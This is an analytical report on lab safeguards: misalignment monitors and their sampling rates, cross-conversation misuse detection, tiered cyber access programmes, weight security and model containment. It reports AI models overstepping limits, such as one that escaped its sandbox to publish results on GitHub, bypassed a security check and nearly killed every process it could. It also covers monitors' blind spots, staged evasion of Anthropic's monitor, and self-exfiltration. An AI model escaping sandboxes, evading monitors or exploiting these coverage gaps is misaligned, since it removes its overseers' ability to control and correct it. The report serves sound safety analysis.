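OpenAI's misalignment monitor both watches and blocks activity, so blocking is not limited to classifiers. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised.

Unlike a biology classifier, which checks whether text would help someone make a weapon, the misalignment monitor checks whether the model has gone beyond what its user or developer allowed. It needs information about the task, the permissions and the earlier steps, because an action such as deleting a folder may be right in one task and a serious violation in another.

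The labs don't follow this distinction when naming their systems. Anthropic, for example, uses the name "classifier" for a system that functions as a misalignment monitor. Anthropic built it after its models gained access to real systems during tests, and it detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

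### Looking for misuse across conversations

Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as focusing on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions", and reports that the company uses both automated systems and human reviewers. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026): someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer could have good reasons for either question, but together they may point to a planned attack.

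Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Comparing requests also helps to find stolen accounts. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's account or key against that customer, and caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time.

A lab needs records to make such comparisons. Many business customers had zero data retention, meaning the lab doesn't keep their prompts and answers after processing them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required these customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and these reviewers cannot alter the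 log of what they open.

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. Its August Risk Report, as quoted by Axios, said the rule posed "real risks to our business success" but was essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. Some customers were subject to it only briefly. On 19 August, OpenAI announced an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic reversed its decision less than three months after introducing the requirement.

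In both companies' replacements, automated systems search for patterns over time while the data stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that keeps the data on its own infrastructure, encrypted with the customer's keys.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in who receives the alert. OpenAI gets a signal giving the type and severity of the suspected activity, and can use it to decide whether to act against the account. It doesn't see the conversation unless the customer shares it. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, and Anthropic's employees don't have to review anything.

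Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, because the bank wants to stop the misuse. It would be a poor defence if the people who received the alert were the ones misusing the model. OpenAI could still act in that case, but only on the automated signal. A human reviewer reading the conversation may be able to tell a security tester from a criminal, and OpenAI gives up that check unless the customer cooperates.

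Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without data retention until the new system was ready. The classifiers still applied, but for these customers Anthropic temporarily gave up a layer it had called essential only weeks earlier. By Anthropic's own reasoning, this left a gap, because it had argued that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was not enough.

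### How Anthropic samples its own agents

Inside the company, Anthropic uses Claude models to review the work of other Claude models after the fact. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes two monitors. An output monitor reads only what an agent writes, including its chain of thought. A full-context monitor also reads the prompt, which normally contains the earlier steps of the task. By August, according to rud.is, Anthropic had moved the full-context monitor to a newer model, and the coverage was as follows:

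| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with written reasoning, common agent tools | Output | All |
| Other answers with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Actions with real effects, common coding-agent tools | Full-context | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Full-context | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Full-context | 0.02%, inconsistently |

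The full-context monitor also reads everything that the output monitor flags. Its sampling rates are less concerning for long tasks, because a sample from late in a task can reveal an earlier violation. If Anthropic samples 25% of steps independently, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one step of a ten-step task. At 0.2%, the chance is 2% for ten steps and 18% for a hundred. According to a commentary on rud.is, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the kind of traffic sampled at 0.2%. That is hard to reconcile with its account of the main incident, which took place in the UK AI Security Institute's tests rather than in Anthropic's internal work.

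Monitoring also depends on how well the monitor detects attacks in the transcripts it processes. In April, Anthropic reported that the full-context monitor flagged all five transcripts from an internal exercise in which staff staged attacks. In February and March, a METR staff member had spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring. The monitor stopped about three-quarters of the strategies that took medium effort, but almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. Anthropic has since patched some of the weaknesses this test exposed.

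Even a correct flag may not reach a person. A second stage discards about 95% of the full-context monitor's flags, and researchers read around 50 records a week from the whole system. Anthropic tested the second stage by hiding the five staged transcripts in a day of real traffic. Four got through, but five is too few to estimate a reliable rate. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached the researchers, probably because Anthropic had designed the second stage to prioritise more serious risks.

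rud.is describes another deletion that was not monitored. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

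### Would a misaligned model give itself away?

Anthropic still expects this imperfect system to produce evidence of serious misbehaviour. It argues that a model willing to attack would probably do so several times, and that the monitors need to catch it only once.

Suppose a model has many opportunities to attack and decides independently each time. If it attacks λ times on average, the chance of exactly one attack is about λe^(−λ), which peaks at 37% when λ is 1. So the chance that the model never attacks or attacks at least twice is always at least 63%, which is Anthropic's point.

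However, when λ is 1, more than half of that 63% is the chance that the model never attacks. Among models that do attack, only about 42% attack more than once. When λ is 2, that share rises to 69%. The argument is therefore stronger for a model that misbehaves fairly often than for one that does so very rarely. Offline monitoring also helps mainly when Anthropic can undo the damage. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that change a model's weights or instructions so that no later attack follows. It also doesn't expect the monitors to catch deliberate underperformance reliably.

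The system depends partly on secrecy. Anthropic left the system's most serious known weaknesses out of the public version of the document so that they would not enter search results or training data. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the main weaknesses, the model did not name them. This is reasonable evidence about Mythos Preview, but Anthropic would have to repeat the test for each more capable model.

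In April, the offline monitors did not cover reinforcement learning, which had its own monitors, or most evaluations. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. By the end of August, it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. Meeting its "eyes on everything" goal, which extends to all critical AI development, would fix much of the coverage problem but produce many more flags, so Anthropic would need either more reviewers or a better way to choose what they read.

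### From single actions to whole trajectories

OpenAI has less of a coverage problem. Its monitor for internal coding agents, which ran on GPT-5.4, reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and flagged problems within 30 minutes, according to AI News. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's reasoning and actions in a task. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. The monitor normally received the whole conversation, including the chain of thought and the results of each action, but staff saw only the interactions it flagged.

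This monitor found every incident that employees had reported, and others that they had missed. It is clearly better than relying on employees to notice, though the comparison can't reveal incidents that both missed. Monitoring also helped OpenAI find that its own instructions had encouraged an agent's attempt to disguise what it was doing. Rewording the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

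Thirty minutes is quick for a review, but an agent can publish or delete something in seconds. OpenAI ran into this problem with a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model was supposed to post some results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. Instead, it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another task, it got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

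OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that judges the whole trajectory while the task is still running. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue after a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

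That judgement may be a little generous. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no harm partly by luck, because it timed out before it ran.

With Astra, OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to all external use in which the model has tools, "with significant compute cost". This is the clearest difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. In an April document about Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it often learns of very strange behaviour outside the company from users' ratings, emails and social media posts. Users can report only what they notice, and someone who has left an agent to work overnight may notice very little. Mythos Preview had only a small number of outside customers, so Anthropic may since have added other measures for its widely available models.

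### How much depends on the chain of thought

An action alone is often ambiguous. An agent may open a file of passwords because its task requires it or because it is looking for a way past a restriction, and its written reasoning may reveal the actual reason. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

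Monitoring a model's reasoning works only as long as the model writes down what matters. A developer can accidentally undermine this by penalising the model in training for what it writes in its reasoning, because the model may learn to stop writing it instead of behaving better. Anthropic discovered in spring 2026 that configuration errors had caused some of its training runs to use the chain of thought in this way, and it added technical measures to make this less likely to happen again. When it introduced real-time monitoring in its higher-risk training environments, it changed the design to avoid teaching the model to evade the monitor.

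OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could evade its monitors in some adversarial tests. OpenAI said these results make it important to develop ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought. It added that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

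Astra's lower rate of violations is good news, but part of the evidence for it is harder to interpret because monitorability declined. When a monitor flags a new model less often than an old one, the new model may be behaving better or may be harder to catch. OpenAI's decoy tests mostly avoid this problem because OpenAI counted attacks on forbidden systems rather than suspicious thoughts.

A monitor can sometimes detect misbehavior from an agent's actions alone. Anthropic tested its full-context monitor on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent tries to complete a hidden side task. The monitor caught 97% of attempts when the agent wrote out its reasoning at length and 94% when it did not. Losing the extended reasoning could matter much more for sabotage that looks like an honest mistake, such as a subtle error in an experiment.

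### Google DeepMind's listed options

Google's framework lists monitoring and escalation, with chain-of-thought monitoring to be added if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitoring on Astra. Google's framework describes options rather than a system in operation, so it gives no sampling rates or response times to compare with the other labs'.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with extending the framework to misalignment and internal deployment, but finds it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. This matters for escalation because an alert is of little use if the people who receive it cannot act on it.

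Some outside evidence covers Google. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to unpublished company information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion. METR found it plausible that agents inside these companies could have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents keep working on their own without any person knowing, and that they might have had a reason to do so. This is a reason to take internal monitoring seriously at all four companies, but it does not show whose monitoring is best. The assessment ended in March, before OpenAI released Astra and before Anthropic widened its coverage.

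### What it costs to block

The systems that cover the most traffic are not always the ones that can stop an action in time:

| System | Coverage | Delay | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offline monitors | All to 0.02% of internal traffic, depending on its type | After the action | None, though separate controls restrict the most autonomous agents |
| Anthropic's test-environment classifier | Internal cyber evaluations, with a similar system in higher-risk training | Before the action runs | Blocks the action and ends the task |
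| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 monitor | More than 99.9% of internal coding-agent traffic | Up to 30 minutes | None; OpenAI planned to add it |
| OpenAI's long-running model monitor | Limited internal use | During the task | Pauses the session |
| OpenAI's Astra monitor in products | All use with tools | During the task | Stops the task or asks the user |

A lab can't simply use its offline monitor to block actions. In April, Anthropic's full-context monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. Offline, a false alarm uses only some computing and perhaps a reviewer's time. If a live monitor wrongly stopped 1% of steps and its false alarms were independent, a 100-step task would have a 63% chance of being interrupted at least once. A monitor that blocks therefore has to be more accurate, or flag less and so miss more.

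OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its long-running monitor conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt users less. Letting the user resume after a false alarm makes frequent interruptions easier to tolerate, but also gives the final decision to someone who wants the task finished. If most alarms are false, users may start to dismiss them without looking closely.

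## Who may use which capabilities

A classifier decides whether to allow a particular request or answer, while access control lets a lab decide what a user may do, usually before the user has asked for anything. Two people can therefore get different responses to the same request. For example, a lab might block an ordinary customer who asks for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) but help a firm hired by banks to test their defences.

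Labs restrict access in several ways. They can withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that about 50 organisations had the model at first and that Anthropic planned to add around 150. The organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. A lab can also release a restricted version to everyone and a more permissive one to a few, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Labs can exempt vetted users from particular filters, or suspend an account after signs of misuse.

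Anthropic's Fable and its restricted version, Mythos, are the same model, so permission to use Mythos is in effect an exemption from some of Fable's safeguards. By contrast, OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training Astra further for authorised vulnerability research, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. An exemption from Astra's filters would therefore not give a customer access to GPT-6 Cyber.

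### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

For six months, Anthropic ran Glasswing alongside a programme that relaxed the cyber safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. In October it combined the two and created three tiers of access, which it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

The lowest tier, Defense Access, is for people who protect systems, including individual researchers and open-source maintainers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals verify their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, while organisations also provide their registration details. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

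Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission. An established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent credit for a published vulnerability. A company's internal team needs more, including proof of a security programme and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The organisation must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and limits outbound network traffic. An attestation is weaker evidence than an inspection, although Anthropic's developer console enforces some requirements, such as the limit on the number of users.

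The top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Even in this tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, physical damage and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. All three tiers relax only the cyber safeguards, so a security team using Mythos is still subject to the biology filters.

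Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives test results for each level of safeguards. Anthropic had Opus 5.5 attempt each of ten multi-stage simulated cyber operations five times. Without programme membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34. The safeguards therefore loosen most between Defense and Red Team Access, where Anthropic also starts asking for much stronger evidence about the applicant.

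### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into Blue and Red tiers in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that trusted defenders need advanced AI before attackers use it at scale. Blue is open to organisations and individual adults, and reduces some general models' refusals of work such as analysing malware. Red is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks or advanced vulnerability research. It covers more models, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval.

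OpenAI may ask applicants about their identity, their security expertise and the work they plan to do. It also considers whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's criteria are less specific than Anthropic's lists of acceptable evidence, so applicants have a harder time predicting the decision. After approval, an administrator must enable access for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, reduced refusals stay off until the user turns them on.

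Access to Astra has widened less than OpenAI planned. In September, OpenAI intended to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions from the first testers to Daybreak Blue. By the end of November, Blue users got reduced refusals on Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval too. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore has to use another model, such as GPT-6 Sol, for work that Astra's standard safeguards block.

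| Access level | Who can apply | What approval provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Organisations and individuals | Fewer blocks on defensive work; no default limit on users |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit development; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations | The fewest cyber blocks; up to 25 users |
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models |
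| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | The specialised GPT-6 model |

Google has also restricted access to its cyber model and to Gemini 4 Argon. Its framework mentions user verification and account moderation but has no eligibility rules like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so it doesn't show whether Google's vetting is stricter or looser than theirs.

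### When vetting adds protection and when it removes it

Whether a trusted-access programme makes a model safer depends on what the lab would otherwise do. If Anthropic would otherwise give everyone Mythos without cyber filters, restricting it to vetted organisations adds a lot of protection. If everyone would otherwise use Fable with its filters on, the same programme removes a safety layer for some customers.

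In its 2024 plan, Anthropic called vetting a "compensating control" for customers who needed different safeguards. Vetting would replace some of the protection that a filter would have provided. Anthropic planned to judge partners on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use was.

Vetting has to be very accurate to fully replace a classifier. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious and a classifier stops 99% of them. One user in a million then gets dangerous help. To be equally safe per person without the classifier, vetting has to make malicious people 100 times rarer among approved users than in the general public.

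The risk also depends on how many users are exempt. With a million public users, the classifier in this example lets one malicious person through. If vetting makes malicious users only ten times rarer, a group of 10,000 exempt users would contain 0.1 malicious people on average, adding about a tenth to the total. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users per organisation are therefore useful even if its vetting is imperfect. However, the example leaves out stolen accounts and treats all dangerous help as equally harmful, although exempt users may get much more of it.

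### A stolen or misused account

An attacker could avoid the filters by stealing a vetted customer's access, so a stolen password should not be enough to get in. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for Red Team Access, and OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key.

API keys are a weaker point because software can use them without a person signing in. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview had access for about two weeks. Anthropic now requires Defense customers to replace their keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in that period will work for another three and a half days on average, which is long enough for an AI agent to carry out an attack. From 15 December, Anthropic will not allow long-lived keys in the Defense tier, and its developer console already requires customers in the two higher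 tiers to turn API keys off. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from networks it has approved, so a stolen key would not be enough by itself.

None of this helps much if the attacker controls a computer inside the customer's organisation, because the requests then come from an approved device and network. The model may still refuse, and the lab may still block the most destructive actions. Beyond that, the lab depends on monitoring. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data for monitoring, but makes exceptions for some customers who already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models.

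A dishonest employee is harder to stop than a thief because the employee has passed the checks and may really work as a security tester, so an attack on a stranger's server could look like an ordinary job. International Business Times reports that OpenAI checks whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. That should help when the model goes beyond its task, but less when the user has lied about having permission. It also reports that the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without deployment safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. This is a large improvement against misalignment, but the model can stay within bounds while doing a harmful task that a malicious user chose.

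Vetting an organisation also does not mean vetting everyone in it. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, whether or not they do security work. The Defense safeguards limit the risk, since they still blocked most attempts in Anthropic's test. The higher tiers restrict access to people on the team named in the application.

Once a lab notices misuse, it can suspend the account. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations. Suspension stops further help but can't undo an attack. If the account was stolen, suspension also cuts off the legitimate defenders, possibly while they are dealing with the intrusion. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to regain the exemption.

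### From an exception to the normal route

Access controls came first in Anthropic's 2024 list because they act first, but Anthropic meant exemptions for special cases such as safety testing.

By October 2026, Anthropic's public models blocked most cyber work, so security professionals needed an exemption to use them for much of their ordinary job. Anthropic says this is because defenders and attackers use the same skills. To confirm that a flaw is serious, a defender may need to write the same exploit an attacker would use. A more accurate classifier would not fully solve this, because a defender's request may read the same as an attacker's, so the lab needs to know who is asking and whether they have permission.

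Access control also let Anthropic share Mythos Preview with defenders before it had adequate filters. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards against the misuse of such a model's cyber capabilities. Keeping the model entirely to itself would have left defenders no chance to find flaws with it before similar models became widely available.

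Restricting access makes work harder for people who have legitimate uses but are not in a programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder users more at launch than it wanted in the long run.

### Who gets the protection

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners used these models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 have so far been rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because the partners' figures come from a survey of only some partners.

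Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Two days after publishing these figures, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The figures also don't show how many of the flaws partners would have found with a public model, or therefore how much of the benefit came from special access.

Some of the benefit reaches people outside the programmes. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI used the model to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that the browser's owners have patched them. Everyone who installs the update is safer, including people without access to the model. But when a bank finds flaws in its own internal software, the benefit goes mainly to that bank and its customers, so the labs' choice of members matters much more.

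An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains some of these choices. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns about where the capability might end up are sensible, but they mean a competent defender can miss out on access because of its country or clients, even if it has done nothing wrong.

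Smaller organisations have a further disadvantage, because they may lack the staff to pass the checks or use the results. The labs have tried to reduce this disadvantage. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes security firms that use OpenAI's models on behalf of their customers. Anthropic offers open-source projects free scans. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that companies on the Enterprise plan can also scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a security product. This last approach is promising because it helps customers find flaws without giving them direct access to the model.

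Some security researchers still object that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The objection is strong for tasks that open models already do well, since restricting defenders does little to stop attackers. It is weaker for work that only the most capable restricted models can do, because releasing those models to everyone would also help attackers.

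The US government also has a say in some of these decisions. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reports that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to roll back access to Mythos 5 on 12 June over national security risks. Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to provide it to more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible for Specialized Access, in the United States and abroad. For now, a foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid with that access has to satisfy Anthropic, whose review also involves the US government.

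## Protecting model weights and containing models

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the lab's filters, monitoring and access rules. A capable thief can also train the model to stop refusing requests and teach it what the lab filtered out of its training data.

Theft can therefore do more lasting damage than a jailbreak, which may stop working within days of its discovery. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic warned that a thief would have the persistent access that a long weapons project needs. But when it revised its policy in May 2025, Anthropic argued that the main danger is large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. This is reasonable if the thief keeps the model private, but a thief could also publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power could then use them, and Anthropic could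 not patch the copies.

### Keeping attackers out and keeping the model in

Some controls both protect the weights from attackers and contain the model. A limit on outbound traffic, for example, slows both a human thief and a model trying to copy itself to an outside computer. Google explicitly counts its security measures as protection against this kind of self-exfiltration.

Many controls help to protect weights or to contain models, but not both. A login that resists phishing may stop an outsider, but it does little against a model already running inside the lab. A model can also do harm without taking its weights anywhere, since an internet connection is enough for it to attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

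### How the controls against theft work

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls, including several that protect employees' devices and logins. Anthropic allows only approved software to run on these devices (binary allowlisting), so a malicious program sent to an employee's laptop should not start. Employees' physical security keys are tied to the real login site, so they won't work on a fake one. An attacker who steals a valid login token cannot use it from outside approved networks, and privileged users have to log in again every hour.

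An attacker who controls an employee's computer can send requests from an approved device, so the main remaining obstacle is two-party control. Under the system Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Permission then expires automatically. The attacker would have to deceive or compromise two people, although a busy colleague might approve a plausible request without much thought.

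Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its detection software block less sophisticated malware. An attacker could instead tamper with software already on the list, or with a component that Anthropic's programmers use. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews and cryptographic signatures for some changes to sensitive code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time but would be a weakness if Claude were the threat.

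Encryption protects copies of the weights, including checkpoints (the versions a lab saves during training), because a thief who takes an encrypted file also needs the key. OpenAI encrypts its weights in storage and while they move between machines, and requires several people to approve access. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encrypting the stored files offers little protection against an attacker who controls that computer.

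The people best placed to steal weights are employees who already have access. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections cover "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have access or can request it. Two-party control should still make theft harder for sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic does not claim to be secure against them. In 2025 it argued that too few employees could steal a model to significantly affect the risk. This argument is weaker for espionage than for accidents, because accidents become more likely as more people have access, while a foreign government needs to recruit only one or two people.

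Anthropic also offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own, so the security of the weights depends partly on how well other companies implement them.

### How a traffic limit slows a theft

Most of these controls are common in companies that take security seriously. A limit on outbound traffic is more specific to AI because it relies on the weights being very large. A four-kilobyte text answer is a billionth the size of a four-terabyte model, so a lab can let many answers out and still make copying the model slow.

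The table assumes that the weights take up four terabytes (Anthropic says only that its weights are "multi-terabyte") and that security staff have a 10% chance of noticing the theft each day it continues. These figures and the speeds are invented.

| Speed available to the thief | Time to copy the weights | Chance of detection before the copy is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (no limit) | 53 minutes | 0.4% |
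| 100 megabits per second (the whole limit) | 3.7 days | 32% |
| 10 megabits per second (a tenth of the limit) | 37 days | 98% |

The limit only gives the lab more time to notice the theft, so it is of little use without good monitoring. The last figure is also too optimistic, because a slow transfer is harder to notice on any given day than a fast one.

A thief could cut the 37 days to about nine by storing each weight less precisely, which could shrink the file to a quarter of its size but would lower the model's quality somewhat. If the limit applied to each machine separately, sending parts of the full file from 50 machines would take only 18 hours. The lab therefore has to limit the total flow of data out of the protected environment. Even then, the limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk or stealing something small, such as a password.

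Anthropic called its traffic limits "preliminary" when it introduced them in May 2025. It expected eventually to tighten them until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying a model undetected. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic also said it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to work out where its data was going, which helped it detect intrusions.

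### Containing a model during training

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model has permission to do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut off the whole computer cluster, so a model that escapes its sandbox should still be unable to reach the internet.

Layered barriers work only if they do not share a weakness. OpenAI says it designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service is not enough to get out. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent access rights. A simple mistake can still defeat the design. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet through an error in the system that looks up web addresses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after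 models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The barriers are largely software, and OpenAI's models are becoming very good at finding software flaws. OpenAI found in a test that Astra could escape a well-protected browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control. CNA reported that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Linux runs on many servers, and many sandboxes depend on its kernel, the core of the operating system.

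None of this proves that either model could escape from OpenAI's training systems, which have several barriers and may be better protected than the targets in these tests. OpenAI tests its systems by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a sensible test, but when OpenAI trains a more capable model, the environment will inevitably have been tested mostly against weaker ones.

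OpenAI says that its new containment controls required substantial engineering work and delayed its research at great cost. On 18 August, OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold until it could move them to safer systems, and it was giving priority to safety and alignment research.

The other two labs have published less about how they contain models. In February 2026, Anthropic described safeguards for autonomous coding agents that combined sandboxes with access to approved websites and some internal tools. This access lets an agent do more useful work than it could with no connection, but each approved site or tool is also a possible way out of the sandbox. Google mentions processing untrusted inputs in sandboxes as an example of a security measure.

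### Security targets by capability

The research organisation RAND defines security levels (SLs) by how strong an attacker they should withstand, which a list of controls does not show. Roughly, SL2 should withstand opportunistic professional hackers, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of the most capable state agencies, and SL5 even those agencies' highest-priority operations.

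Google ties its recommendations to this scale and adds its own level, SL2+, which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the specific measures RAND suggests. Anthropic refers to the scale only in its industry-wide recommendations. OpenAI has its own High and Critical standards, and its governance framework does not give a RAND level for its security.

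| Capability | Google's recommendation | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry | OpenAI's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic skills or limited resources make weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | High standard |
| Creating novel chemical or biological weapons | No separate level | Roughly SL4 | Critical: halt development until a standard exists |
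| Cyberattacks | SL2+ | No separate level | High standard, or a halt at Critical |
| Large-scale manipulation | SL2+ | No separate level | No specific standard |
| Accelerating AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4 if the acceleration is dramatic | High standard |
| Fully automating AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 | Critical: halt development until a standard exists |

The rows match only approximately because each company defines capabilities differently. OpenAI's High level for AI research, for instance, requires a model to be as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineering assistant, while Google's SL3 applies once AI has substantially accelerated progress.

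Google recommends only SL2+ for weapons because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. A more capable group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and Google says that a leak could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that states might want the model but expects automated defence to limit the damage, so it thinks the benefits of higher security don't justify the harm to innovation. That expectation is plausible where defenders can find and install fixes quickly, but less so for old equipment that is hard to update.

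Google sees a greater danger in AI research capabilities, because a thief could use the stolen model to develop more powerful ones. It recommends only SL3 for models that accelerate the research, because it expects much of the benefit to come from several models working together with a company's internal systems, which a thief would not get from the weights. This matters less for models that can fully automate the research, and Google recommends SL4 for them despite the drawbacks.

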